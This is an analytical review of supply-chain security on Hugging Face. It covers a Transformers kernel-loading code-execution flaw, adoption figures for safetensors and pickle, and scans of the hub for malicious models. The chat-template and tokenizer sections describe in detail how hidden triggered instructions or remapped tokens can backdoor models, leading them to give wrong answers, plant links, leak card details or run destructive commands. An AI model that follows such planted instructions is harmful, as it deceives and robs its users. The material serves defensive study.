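In 2026 researchers at Pluto Security published details of a flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372, that let a repository's configuration file run code even when developers had left `trust_remote_code` set to false. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* traces the flaw to a feature that downloads kernels, pieces of code that speed up calculations on particular hardware.

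The Transformers library copied nearly every field in `config.json` into its own internal settings. One of these settings selected a kernel, and its value could be the name of a Hugging Face repository. An attacker could therefore publish a model whose configuration named a kernel repository they controlled. During an ordinary load, Transformers would download the Python package from that repository and import it without a warning, regardless of the format of the weights. The trust setting applied to custom model code but not to kernels loaded this way.

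Pluto Security says the vulnerability affects versions 4.56.0 (released on 29 August 2025) through 5.2.x, and only when the optional `kernels` package is installed. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-4372* reproduces an official description that covers all versions before 5.3.0. The narrower range is probably right, since Pluto Security identifies the change that introduced the vulnerable path. Both agree that version 5.3.0 fixed the vulnerability.

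Hugging Face released that version on 4 March 2026, ten days after Pluto Security's first report. The release notes listed a security vulnerability among several routine kernel fixes, without explaining that attackers could use it to run code. The official vulnerability record did not appear until 24 May, and SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) brought the flaw wider attention on 4 June. For almost three months, users had a fix available but little reason to install it quickly. Near the end of that period, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installations.

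Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions while the flaw was open. Far fewer machines were exposed, because automated systems download the library repeatedly and most installations lacked the `kernels` package, which had about 1.7 million downloads over the same period. Pluto Security argues that the package was most common on machines with graphics processors, where the most valuable data and credentials are likely to be. That may well be true, but its claim that every installation on those machines included the package is hard to reconcile with the download counts. Pluto Security demonstrated the flaw on its own test machine and does not report a real attack that used it.

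The fix stops configuration files from changing two internal settings and requires `trust_remote_code` for kernels from outside an official Hugging Face organisation. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of fields that a configuration may change, with all others blocked. A list of forbidden fields protects users only if it includes every dangerous field, including any that programmers add later.

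Other flaws suggest that the problem recurs. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes one in version 5.2.0's code for loading LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. A setting in the repository could override the user's choice about trusting remote code. In December 2025, Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) reported that converting a malicious checkpoint for SEW, a family of speech models, could run code because the converter executed text from the file without properly checking it. The trust setting protects users only if programmers put adequate checks on every route by which a model can run code. Pluto Security therefore advises organisations to load models in isolated environments without production credentials, whatever their settings.

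### How a chat template adds text that the user never sees

A language model receives a conversation as a single text. The chat template marks where each message begins and ends and who wrote it, in the format the model learned in training. It can also add a system message, which usually contains the developer's instructions. Models learn to give system messages more authority than user requests.

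Most chat templates use Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions and loops. A template could therefore add the instruction "Answer in French" whenever a conversation mentions Peru. A user who asked for the capital of Peru would get a reply in French and might conclude that the model has an odd habit, because the added instruction does not appear in the chat window. If the user asked about Chile, the template would add nothing and the model would behave normally.

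An attacker can use the same logic with a harmful instruction, without changing the weights or having access to the model while it runs. The phrase that activates the instruction is called a trigger, and a model that misbehaves only in response to a trigger has a backdoor. Earlier research mostly studied backdoors that attackers train into the weights. Changing a template takes only a few lines of text and much less effort than training.

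A template may also be able to call Python functions if the engine that runs it is not restricted. In 2024, developers fixed such a flaw in `llama-cpp-python`, which connects Python programs to `llama.cpp`.

### Testing templates with hidden instructions

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this attack on 18 open-weight models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with its original template and with an altered one, each with and without the trigger phrase in the prompt. Comparing the four combinations let them separate the effect of the hidden instruction from any effect of the trigger phrase itself.

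In one test, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. In others, it was to include a web address chosen by the researchers, visibly, inside a hidden comment, or in encoded form. For each combination, the researchers used 500 questions in the factual test and 100 or 200 in the address tests. The table gives averages across the models.

| Outcome | Original template, no trigger | Altered template with trigger |
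|---|---|---|
| Correct factual answers | 89.6% | 14.8% |
| Planted address, visible | 0% | 90% |
| Planted address, in a hidden comment | 0% | 81% |
| Planted address, encoded | 0% | 67% |

The wrong answers were fluent and often close to the truth. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father wanted for him, one model said medicine instead of the priesthood. A reader who didn't know the answer would have had no reason to doubt it. Some models almost always complied. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters answered correctly only 0.2% of the time. The Qwen models averaged 25.3% correct, the highest of any family.

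Without the trigger, the altered template produced exactly the same text as the original, so it made little difference. Ordinary tests are therefore unlikely to expose such a template unless they include the trigger. The researchers' triggers were polite requests for precision or references, which an attacker could expect users to write on their own.

The attack also worked in all four inference engines (the programs that run a model) that Fogel and colleagues tried: `llama.cpp`, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. With three of the models, success rates differed from those in `llama.cpp` by less than 5% on average. Switching engines therefore offers little protection if the new engine uses the same template.

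#### Agents

A hidden instruction can do more damage when a model controls tools. Fogel and colleagues tested three models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as banking and travel while an attacker tries to redirect them. With the trigger, Mistral-8B carried out the attacker's task in 61% of cases and GPT-OSS-20B in 69%, compared with at most 0.8% without it. Qwen3-8B carried out the attacker's task in only 19% of triggered cases.

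The researchers attribute Qwen3-8B's lower rate to how it reasons, not to a safety property. In most failed attacks, the model focused on the user's task or reached its token limit before it finished thinking. This distinction is debatable, since a model that ignores a planted instruction and continues the user's work has resisted the attack, whatever the reason.

On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attack succeeded 83% of the time with Mistral-8B. Two defences that mark or surround outside text barely reduced that rate, because the template placed the attacker's instruction among the developer's. A third defence cut the rate to 36% but also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks. The paper's claim that the attack bypassed every tested defence is therefore slightly too strong, though none of the defences was practical.

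Fogel and colleagues also tried the attack on two widely used agent programs. In all four runs with the trigger, a browser agent in a mock online shop sent the test customer's card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. It did not send the details in three runs without the trigger. The other program, a coding agent, added a hostile script to a web application when the user asked for a version ready for release. These few runs in prepared settings show that the attack can work in complete programs, but they give little evidence of how reliable it would be elsewhere.

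#### Detection and limits

The researchers uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and deleted them after its scans raised no warning. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, but neither had committed to a fix by publication. A separate laboratory study, *BadTemplate* (2026), also found that Hugging Face's checks and reviews of the template by another language model were largely ineffective.

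Templates are readable plain text, and a user can compare one with the version from the model's original publisher. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this, but they warn that a difference doesn't prove tampering, because honest developers also change templates, for example to add safety instructions. They suggest that hubs look for templates that search a user's message for a phrase and then add instructions. But an attacker who knew the rules could disguise the code.

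Manual review of chat templates may be practical. In April 2026 Hugging Face had about 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct chat templates, according to Fogel and colleagues. A small team could read them all, approve the good ones, and then check only new or altered versions.

It is uncertain whether the attack would work as well on the strongest current models. Fogel and colleagues found that models better at following instructions were generally easier to exploit, but did not establish that one caused the other. Developers could train a model to follow system messages in general but refuse those that tell it to deceive or rob the user. The tested models mostly did not refuse, but they were all fairly small by late 2026 standards.

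The effect sizes come from laboratory tests and do not measure how many people attackers have harmed. However, the templates Düzgün found on Hugging Face show that attackers have adopted the method.

### Altered tokenizers

A chat template can change a model's input, and an altered tokenizer can also change the answer after the model has produced it. A model outputs token numbers, and the tokenizer converts each one to text. Suppose token 3,021 stands for "safe" and somebody changes its entry in the vocabulary to "unsafe". The weights and the calculation stay the same, so a model that classifies a document as safe still outputs 3,021, but the user reads "unsafe".

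*Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026), written for the security company HiddenLayer, demonstrated such changes. In Phi-4, Microsoft's language model, replacing the text of a single token could send web requests through another server or turn a harmless command into a destructive one. A third change added a command to each of the model's tool calls, and that command could copy passwords from the machine. The attack works with safetensors and ONNX models, which keep the vocabulary in `tokenizer.json`, and with GGUF models, which store it inside the model file.

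Fine-tuning usually leaves a model's vocabulary unchanged, so an altered vocabulary can pass from a popular model to its derivatives. If the altered vocabulary decodes the tokens for a harmless command as a harmful one, a safety researcher who reads only the text might attribute the harmful command to the model. The researcher could find the substitution by checking the token IDs.

Before these demonstrations, NVIDIA had warned that tokenizers are easy to edit and that common software does not enforce a one-to-one match between pieces of text and the numbers that represent them. Divyanshu notes that other researchers have altered tokenizers to change when a model refuses requests or to make it use more tokens. According to ControlPlane, HiddenLayer confirmed that, when it published its work, no public automated scanner could detect this kind of tampering.

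The evidence is weaker than for chat templates. Divyanshu shows that particular changes work but does not report success rates across models or an attack on real users. Tampering should be fairly easy to check for when the original publisher is known. Most people who make derivative models have no reason to change existing vocabulary entries, so a user can compare those entries with the original's, although a model with added tokens will not match exactly.

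### Dataset loading scripts

Datasets used to carry a risk similar to that of custom model code. A dataset could include a loading script, a Python file that downloaded the raw files and arranged them into rows. Researchers stored data in many different ways, and these scripts let users load all of it with one command, but that command ran the publisher's code on the user's machine.

Hugging Face gradually withdrew support for these scripts. Its `datasets` library first required users to allow them through `trust_remote_code`. An error message in *HF auto train dataset load_metric error* shows that this requirement applied even to SQuAD, the well-known question set that Fogel and colleagues used. The message included an instruction to read the code before allowing it.

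Scripts were also a danger to Hugging Face, whose website displayed previews of datasets. In a reply in *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, the company said it had disabled previews for datasets with scripts because some people were abusing them. It recommended formats such as CSV and Parquet, which hold rows of data and don't need a publisher's Python code. In August 2024, *remove more script docs* (lhoestq, 2024) removed instructions for writing scripts from the library's documentation. Version 4.0.0 of the library then dropped support for scripts, even for users willing to trust the publisher.

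This closed the route more firmly than a trust setting could, but it also broke existing datasets. NelsonGc reported in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError* that GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, no longer loaded, and a maintainer replied that they did not have time to convert it. Users of CoNLL-2003, a dataset for recognising names in text, received two suggestions in *Cannot load Conll2003*: load a converted copy from another account, or go back to version 3.6.0 or earlier of the library. Going back restores script support and its risk. The converted copy avoids the script, but the user has to trust whoever converted the data.

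The change protects people who load datasets with a current version of the library. It does not cover some other programs that process datasets, including Hugging Face's own. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the July 2026 break-in began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's processing system.

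## Measurements of how widely safetensors is used

Safetensors only protects people who load it, so its benefit depends on how many of the models developers download still come as pickle files. One study reports that 6.6% of models use safetensors, while another found pickle in only 9.3% of popular new repositories. These figures seem to conflict because the studies counted different things. Together they suggest that publishers of popular new models have mostly stopped using pickle, but many older models still include it.

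### Popular repositories from 2023 to 2025

Kellas and colleagues built a loader for pickle files and wanted to know whether people still needed one. They measured which formats repositories used at ten points over about two years, counting only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. For 2023 they used two existing datasets, and in August 2024, November 2024 and March 2025 they collected the data from Hugging Face themselves. The number of repositories that met the download threshold grew from 2,296 to 16,661.

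In March 2025, 44.9% of these repositories contained pickle files, in line with the earlier estimates of 41% to 55% cited in the study. About 21% of the models were available only as pickle files, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. More than 500 of the pickle-only models came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel, so using only well-known publishers does not avoid the format. The paper also gives a count of 4,553 pickle-only repositories, which would be 27% of the March total, and does not explain why this differs from the 21% figure.

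In one study, repositories with pickle files had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month. About 1.7 billion of these, or roughly four-fifths, were from repositories that also offered safetensors, a safer format. The other 400 million were from repositories with only pickle. The study counted downloads by repository, so its figures don't show which file people loaded.

Kellas and colleagues warn that monthly downloads of pickle models were increasing, but the increase doesn't show that developers were relying more on pickle. The whole hub was growing, and an old pickle repository still counts towards the pickle total after somebody adds a safetensors copy.

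### Counting files instead of repositories

In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) counted 22,834 model files in the 4,023 most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face as of March 2024. They identified each file's format from its contents, which is more reliable than using the file extension, as Kellas and colleagues did. Safetensors accounted for 9,368 files (41%), and the other 13,466 (59%) were in formats that the researchers call unsafe.

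Besides pickle files, that group includes 2,357 NumPy files, 1,919 ONNX files and 581 HDF5 files. Without them, 8,609 files remain in pickle or formats built on it, or 38% of the total. Safetensors files therefore already slightly outnumbered pickle files in popular repositories in early 2024.

Researchers disagree about how to classify the other formats. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024), which searched Hugging Face for malicious models, rated ONNX and NumPy as not vulnerable to code injection and HDF5 as partly vulnerable. NumPy files usually hold plain arrays but can also contain pickled objects, so both views have some basis. The case against ONNX is weaker because, in the attack that Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli tested, the victim had to separately run code stored in the file's metadata.

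The paper's summary applies the 59% figure to all models on Hugging Face. The researchers say their sample was large enough for a 2% margin of error, but that margin is valid only for a random sample, and they chose the most downloaded repositories.

### Where the 6.6% figure comes from

Siddiq and colleagues write that only 6.6% of models have adopted safetensors, and treat this as evidence that developers rarely switch to safer formats. They attribute the figure to both their own results and an earlier study. Their tables count custom code rather than weight formats, so the figure probably comes from the earlier study.

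*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces how 1.86 million models on Hugging Face descend from one another. Its appendix gives 6.6% as the share of "models released with weights" that use safetensors. The researchers do not explain how they counted, or how many of the 1.86 million models had weights. For the 6.6% figure, they cite a Hugging Face search page filtered by the library label "safetensors". If they relied on that label, they may have missed repositories that contain safetensors files but carry a different label.

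In April 2026 Hugging Face called safetensors the default format on its site, used by "tens of thousands of models". The company was probably speaking loosely, since even 6.6% of 1.86 million models would be about 123,000. The 6.6% figure is weak evidence of low adoption because the method behind it is not known. Even if it is correct, the other 93.4% do not necessarily use pickle, because models also come in GGUF, ONNX and other formats.

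### Popular models published since mid-2025

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a new pickle scanner, provides the most recent count. It covers 10,023 repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle files, with 9,544 files in total, or about ten per repository. The publishers again included major organisations such as OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. The most popular pickle file had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

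The researchers searched for 13 file extensions that can indicate pickle and found 10,125 suspected files. Hugging Face had pickle scan results for 8,859, which they accepted as confirmation of the format. They checked the other 1,266 themselves, mostly by trying to load them safely or looking inside the archive. They confirmed 685 as pickle, ruled out 580 and could not access one. Nearly half of the files they checked themselves were not pickle, which suggests that counts based on file extensions, including that of Kellas and colleagues, may be somewhat too high.

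This stricter checking explains little of the gap between 9.3% and 44.9%. Even if all 581 excluded files had been pickle, each in a different repository, the share would have risen only to about 15%. The age of the repositories is a more likely explanation, because Kellas and colleagues included every popular repository, however old, while Qin and colleagues included only new ones.

The 9.3% figure is encouraging for developers who mostly use recent models, but it does not measure the share of all popular repositories that contained pickle in 2026. The remaining 90.7% of repositories did not all use safetensors, since some would have used GGUF or another format.

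### Comparing the figures

| Study | Date | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues, 2024 | March 2024 | 22,834 files in the 4,023 most downloaded repositories | 41% safetensors, 38% pickle-based |
| Kellas and colleagues | March 2025 | 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads | 44.9% contain pickle |
| Laufer and colleagues | 2025 | Models with weights, from a dataset of 1.86 million | 6.6% use safetensors |
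| Qin and colleagues | July 2025 to June 2026 | 10,023 new repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads | 9.3% contain pickle |

A repository with one pickle file and a safetensors copy of the same weights counts as containing pickle and as using safetensors, but not as pickle-only. In a count of files, it adds one to each format. One large model split into 30 safetensors files adds 30 to the safetensors total.

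Whether a measurement covers all repositories or only popular ones matters just as much. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected data on 2,669,500 repositories in February 2026 for *Learning From the Best*, a study of what makes models popular. About 1.94 million were at least six months old. Half of those were smaller than 300 MiB, and the researchers removed them because small repositories often had no model files. Only 66,909 of the rest had at least two likes. A percentage of all repositories therefore mostly describes models that few people have shown interest in. Figures for popular repositories are more useful for judging the danger to AI developers, and download counts for each file would be better still.

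### The conversion tool

Much of the early adoption of safetensors came from an automatic conversion tool that Hugging Face runs. Anyone, not only the maintainer, can enter the address of a public repository with PyTorch weights, and the tool makes a safetensors copy. It then opens a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainer can accept, reject or ignore.

Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, examined the history of 1,032 repositories created before the format's release in September 2022 and changed in 2024. Of the 418 commits (recorded changes) that added safetensors files, 95.7% came from accepting the tool's requests. The earliest came six days after the release, when a safetensors contributor added the format to the language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

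The 95.7% figure applies to old models that needed converting. Publishers of new models can save directly in safetensors, which Laufer and colleagues say became the default in 2023. After the security audit, EleutherAI had announced that it, Hugging Face and Stability AI planned to make safetensors the default. Default settings probably explain more of the low pickle share among new models than the conversion tool does, but none of these studies separates the two effects.

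Most maintainers did not respond to the tool's requests. The researchers collected 43,596 requests across 35,094 repositories and found that 83.5% were still open, while maintainers had accepted 13.9%. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Among requests made by Hugging Face's staff, 93% were merged.

This low acceptance rate is compatible with the tool's large role in old repositories. The tool made so many requests that even the small share that maintainers accepted produced thousands of conversions. The 1,032 repositories also all had maintainers who were still making changes.

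The researchers interpret the open requests as a sign that developers distrusted the tool or did not want to use it. That may be true of some, but many maintainers may have abandoned their repositories or missed the request. Some repositories received more than one request, so a maintainer could accept a conversion and leave a duplicate open. The number of open requests shows that voluntary conversion was slow, but it is weak evidence of developers' reasons.

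### What developers said about the format

Only 27 of the requests had at least two comments from people, so there is little direct evidence of maintainers' reasons. Maintainers mainly worried about whether the converted file worked properly. Some reported files that would not load or performed worse than the original, and one found that the converted file produced the output of the original model instead of the refined version.

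On a repository run by Hugging Face, developers discussed how to automate these checks. One difficulty was tied weights, where two parts of a model share the same numbers. PyTorch can store the numbers once, but safetensors forbids overlapping tensors, so the software has to either store a second copy or restore the link when it loads the model. A mistake in this step could change the model's behaviour even if every stored number is correct.

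The researchers also analysed 418 discussions from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face. Developers had trouble installing the library and finding, saving, loading and converting files. Some said a model behaved differently after conversion. The researchers suggest that safetensors may be damaging the weights, but they did not reproduce these problems. Faults in the conversion or loading software are a more likely cause, because the format itself stores the numbers unchanged.

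Developers were also interested in safetensors for reasons other than security. One commenter said the format mattered more for faster loading than for protection. This may have helped adoption, since developers who had never worried about pickle could still benefit from switching.

Safetensors cannot fully replace pickle for some uses. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli note that it does not store a model's architecture or the training state needed to resume an interrupted training run. Developers can keep this information in other files, but many existing programs expect everything in one checkpoint. In one pull request that the 2025 study examined, developers discussed turning off safetensors saving because the model could not support it.

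### Why old pickle files remain

Accepting a conversion request adds a safetensors file but does not delete the pickle file, which maintainers often keep for older software. In the 2025 study, 394 repositories (98.7% of those that had converted) still had their old PyTorch files. This helps explain why 44.9% of popular repositories contained pickle files even as safetensors spread.

Transformers prefers safetensors, so a pickle copy in the same repository goes unused and does no harm. Other programs have not always preferred safetensors, and the researchers found developers asking for changes that would make software choose it first. An attacker who controlled a repository could therefore target users of programs that load the pickle copy by putting harmful code in it and leaving the safetensors file intact.

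Keeping two copies can also cause confusion without an attack. If a maintainer updates the pickle file but forgets the safetensors one, users of different programs get different models under the same name, and two research groups could get different results from what they believe is the same model. Casey, Damian and colleagues recommend deleting the old files after conversion. This would prevent the mismatch and remove the pickle risk for people who use older software, though some of them would first have to update it.

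## Scans of whole hubs for malicious models

Counts of pickle files and custom code show how many models could carry an attack. Since 2024, several teams have searched Hugging Face for models that do carry one. Their results range from five malicious repositories in 3.27 million (about 1.5 per million) to unsafe findings in 3.7% of repositories. The second rate is about 24,000 times the first, mainly because the teams searched different files and counted different things.

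### Scans that read the files

On 12 July 2024 Zhao and colleagues listed 760,999 models and 176,849 datasets on Hugging Face. They left out those with restricted access and examined the remaining 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets, 179.4 terabytes in all. They worked on a copy of the site inside Ant Group, a financial technology company whose bank helped fund the research.

The MalHug tool takes apart pickle files and Keras models and turns suspicious instructions back into readable code without running them. It then traces how data moves through that code. Many legitimate programs read the user's name or open a network connection, but code that sends the name to an unknown server looks like theft. The tool also searches for patterns from known attacks. Experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand. MalHug also examined the loading scripts of the 6,578 datasets that had them.

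The team found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset scripts, published between March 2022 and June 2024. Of the models, 76 used pickle and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. Some gave an attacker remote control of the machine or stole saved passwords. Others were proofs of concept, which researchers upload to show that an attack is possible, so fewer than 91 were real attacks.

Ninety-one malicious models in 705,991 is about 1.3 per 10,000, or 1.6 per 10,000 excluding the 133,058 repositories that contained only a description and a settings file. The choice of denominator changes the rate more for datasets. Nine malicious scripts work out to 0.5 per 10,000 datasets, but 14 per 10,000 datasets that had a script.

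A few months earlier, the security company JFrog had scanned PyTorch and Keras models and reported about 100 with malicious functions. This count excluded false positives, according to Vumetric's *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users’ machines* (2024), but it included proofs of concept. JFrog's researchers told Ars Technica, in an article reposted by l33tdawg (2024), that only 10 of the models were "truly malicious", meaning that loading them compromised the user's security. Most of the others appeared to be harmless tests. We cannot convert JFrog's count into a rate without knowing how many models it scanned.

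### Scans that load the files

Other researchers load each model in an isolated environment and record what the computer does. In their 2024 exploit study, Casey and colleagues tested 12,973 model files this way for actions such as opening a network connection or starting another program. Their tool flagged 86 files, and manual review found 14 of them malicious, or 10.8 per 10,000 files tested.

Nine of the 14 connected to an outside computer and gave it control of the victim's machine. All nine contained the same code with different addresses, so they may come from far fewer than nine attackers. The other five opened a web browser or ran a trivial command, apparently as tests. The 72 false alarms came from files that briefly opened a connection from the machine to itself.

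To check for missed attacks, the researchers examined a random sample of 383 models by hand and found none. The sample was too small to support their conclusion that the tool had missed nothing. If the tool had missed attacks in 0.8% of the models, or roughly 100 of the 12,973 files, a sample of 383 would still have included none of them about one time in 20.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports the most recent scan of this type, which covers new uploads. It describes ModelShield, a tool that traces each operating system request back to the model operation that caused it. This helps ModelShield ignore the thousands of requests that a library such as PyTorch makes on its own. The tool reports a model as malicious only if it detects the model doing something harmful.

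They ran it on 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Of these, 105,000 came from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle, a data science site. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, a rate of 3.9 per 10,000 models scanned there. Ali and Case describe two of the 41 as real-world malware.

At Hugging Face's rate, about 16 of the 40,000 models from the other two sites would have been malicious, so finding none is unlikely to be chance. Attackers may prefer the site with the most users. Publishers on the other sites may also use different file formats, and this kind of scan finds nothing in safetensors files.

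*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports a similar rate from a narrower selection of files. Its tool examined 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from repositories last updated in 2025 and flagged 23, about 2.9 per 10,000. The researchers confirmed by hand that all 23 behaved maliciously, and so report a false-positive rate of 0%. This suggests that the tool's alarms are reliable, but it does not show how many attacks the tool missed. The selection left out formats such as safetensors, so the rate across the whole site would probably be lower.

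Loading models takes much longer than reading their files. ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model. At that speed, one machine would need about 466 days to scan the 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face, not counting downloads. A company with a hundred machines could finish in a week, but a small research team is more likely to scan a selection.

### What the scan of 3.27 million repositories inspected

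Düzgün scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face, but only for some kinds of attack. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the scan parsed 572,184 chat templates without running them. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights. There were more templates than GGUF repositories because models in other formats also have templates.

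The tool that Düzgün released with the results looks for harmful instructions in the chat template and for data hidden after the last tensor of a GGUF file. All five malicious repositories held GGUF files with altered templates, and two also had a hidden program. The scan is therefore best understood as a search for these two techniques, and it gives no estimate of how many of the 3.27 million repositories contained a malicious pickle file or Python script.

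A search like this needs only each file's header and size, not its weights. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, describes an earlier scan of GGUF templates that requested only the part of each file containing the header and template. Düzgün probably did something similar, because downloading 2.56 petabytes in a day would require about 30 gigabytes a second.

The five cases amount to 1.5 per million across all 3.27 million repositories, or 22 per million across GGUF repositories, the only ones where either technique turned up. The second rate is more relevant to people who run GGUF models at home, and it is still well below the rates from scans of pickle files.

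### Unsafe findings and malicious models

The 3.7% rate comes from Protect AI, a security company that scans Hugging Face in partnership with the site. Its *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had examined 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, or almost seven per affected model. If each of those models had its own repository, 3.7% of the repositories were affected.

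Protect AI treats the ability to run code as unsafe "regardless of intent" because attackers can disguise harmful code as something ordinary. This policy is sensible for a company deciding which files to let into its network, since the company can often choose another model. But the resulting count includes models from honest publishers, so it cannot be used to estimate the number of attacks.

That group can be large. Zhao and colleagues' first filter found 4,639 uses of potentially dangerous functions and features, of which 4,231 (91.2%) were calls to `getattr`, a common Python function that looks up part of an object by name. A pickle file can use it to find a method needed to rebuild a model, but an attacker could use it to reach a dangerous function. Hugging Face labels it unsafe. The researchers inspected the arguments passed to `getattr` and found no case of abuse.

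Rarer functions seem to be a much better warning sign. In pickle files, the researchers list 3,775 calls to `getattr` and only 78 to other risky functions, most of which run text as code or start another program. They also found 76 malicious pickle models. A single model can make several calls, so the 78 calls need not come from those 76 models, but the similar counts suggest that a large share of them did. Keras Lambda layers fall in between. The researchers found 72 of them, and 15 models used them maliciously.

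The exploit study by Casey and colleagues also found a large gap between the share of files that could be made malicious and the share that already were. The researchers tried to add a harmless test program to each of 10,528 files in formats they considered unsafe, and succeeded with 10,096 (96%). They summarize this result by describing most models on Hugging Face as "exploitable", but an attacker would still have to replace the file or persuade someone to download an altered copy. About 0.1% of the files they traced already contained something malicious.

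A rough calculation suggests that few of the 51,700 models that Protect AI flagged were malicious. If malicious models were as common among the 1.41 million repositories it scanned as Zhao and colleagues found, there would have been about 180 of them. At the rate that Ali and Case found among new uploads, there would have been about 550. Even if Protect AI had flagged all of them, only between one in 300 and one in 90 of its flagged models would have been malicious.

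The number of unsafe findings also depends on the scanner's rules. In an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models, described in *Taking Security at Face Value*, Protect AI found 3,354 (about 0.8%) that could run code. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked 1,347 of these as unsafe, mostly because it checked fewer formats. Protect AI later added checks for more formats and techniques, which may account for much of the rise from 0.8% to 3.7%.

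Even counts from the same database can differ. For *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) obtained 16,977 flagged models from Protect AI's public database in January 2026, about a third of the number the company had reported nine months earlier. The company's total included merely suspicious findings, which may explain the difference. Publishers or Hugging Face could also have removed some of the models.

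The table puts the rates on a common scale.

| Scan | What it examined | What it counted | Count | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 models | Malicious models, including proofs of concept | 91 | 1.3 |
| Casey and colleagues | 12,973 model files | Malicious files, including apparent tests | 14 | 10.8 |
| Protect AI | 1.41 million repositories | Models with unsafe or suspicious findings | 51,700 | 367 |
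| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* | 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files | Files with malicious behaviour | 23 | 2.9 |
| Ali and Case | 105,000 new models on Hugging Face | Models with malicious behaviour | 41 | 3.9 |
| Düzgün | 3,273,389 repositories | Models with harmful templates | 5 | 0.015 |

Except for Protect AI's, the scans that looked for code in model files found fairly similar rates of malicious models, between 1 and 11 per 10,000. These rates include tests as well as real attacks. JFrog considered about a tenth of its 100 models truly malicious, and Ali and Case classified two of their 41 as real-world malware. If those proportions are typical, the rate of real attacks is ten to twenty times lower.

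Protect AI and JFrog both sell scanners, so they gain if customers believe that model hubs are dangerous. Protect AI used its own product, Guardian, for the 2025 figures, and its earlier article ends by recommending it. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* explains that the company's product Xray scans models on Hugging Face. These interests are a reason to check what the companies counted, but they don't justify dismissing the results. Protect AI says openly that it ignores intent, and JFrog itself reduced its 100 models to 10. The academic teams were also presenting new tools, so they had some interest in finding attacks that other tools had missed.

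### The chance of meeting a malicious model

At the rate that Zhao and colleagues found, 91 malicious repositories in 705,991, somebody who loads 500 repositories chosen at random has about a 6% chance of loading at least one malicious one. The chance that none of the 500 is malicious is (1 − 91/705,991)⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.938.

At Düzgün's rate, the same calculation gives a chance of 0.08%. At Protect AI's rate, the person would almost certainly encounter a flagged model, and could expect about 18. The chance is about 1% if we count only the two models that Ali and Case call real-world malware.

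These percentages don't measure any individual developer's risk, because downloads are concentrated on a few popular models. The scans usually find malicious repositories that strangers have uploaded under new names, and a developer who loads only a few official models from large companies is unlikely to encounter one.

Attackers also target particular groups of users. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that all five of the GGUF repositories offered models that supposedly no longer refused requests. People who look for such models, including some safety researchers, were therefore much more exposed than the average user. One of the five was downloaded 1,488 times within five days of its upload, well above what a typical model on the site gets.

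Nguyen and colleagues provide better evidence of how unevenly people use risky models. They searched public code on GitHub for the names of their 16,977 flagged models and found only 3,757 of them (22.1%). One of these, a sentiment classifier, appeared in 449 projects and had more than 655,000 downloads. Protect AI's database flags it because its pickle file could run code, and Nguyen and colleagues call it vulnerable, not malicious.

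Counting repositories can therefore understate the danger. If an attacker took over that classifier, a scan would count it as one malicious repository, even though it has been downloaded about 270 times as often as Düzgün's five combined.

### What the scans miss

According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories from another malicious campaign on 24 November 2026, two days before Düzgün's scan, so the scan could not include them. The attacker behind two of the five models that the scan found had uploaded them with clean templates and added the harmful instructions on 26 November, the day of the scan, so a search of templates one day earlier would have missed them.

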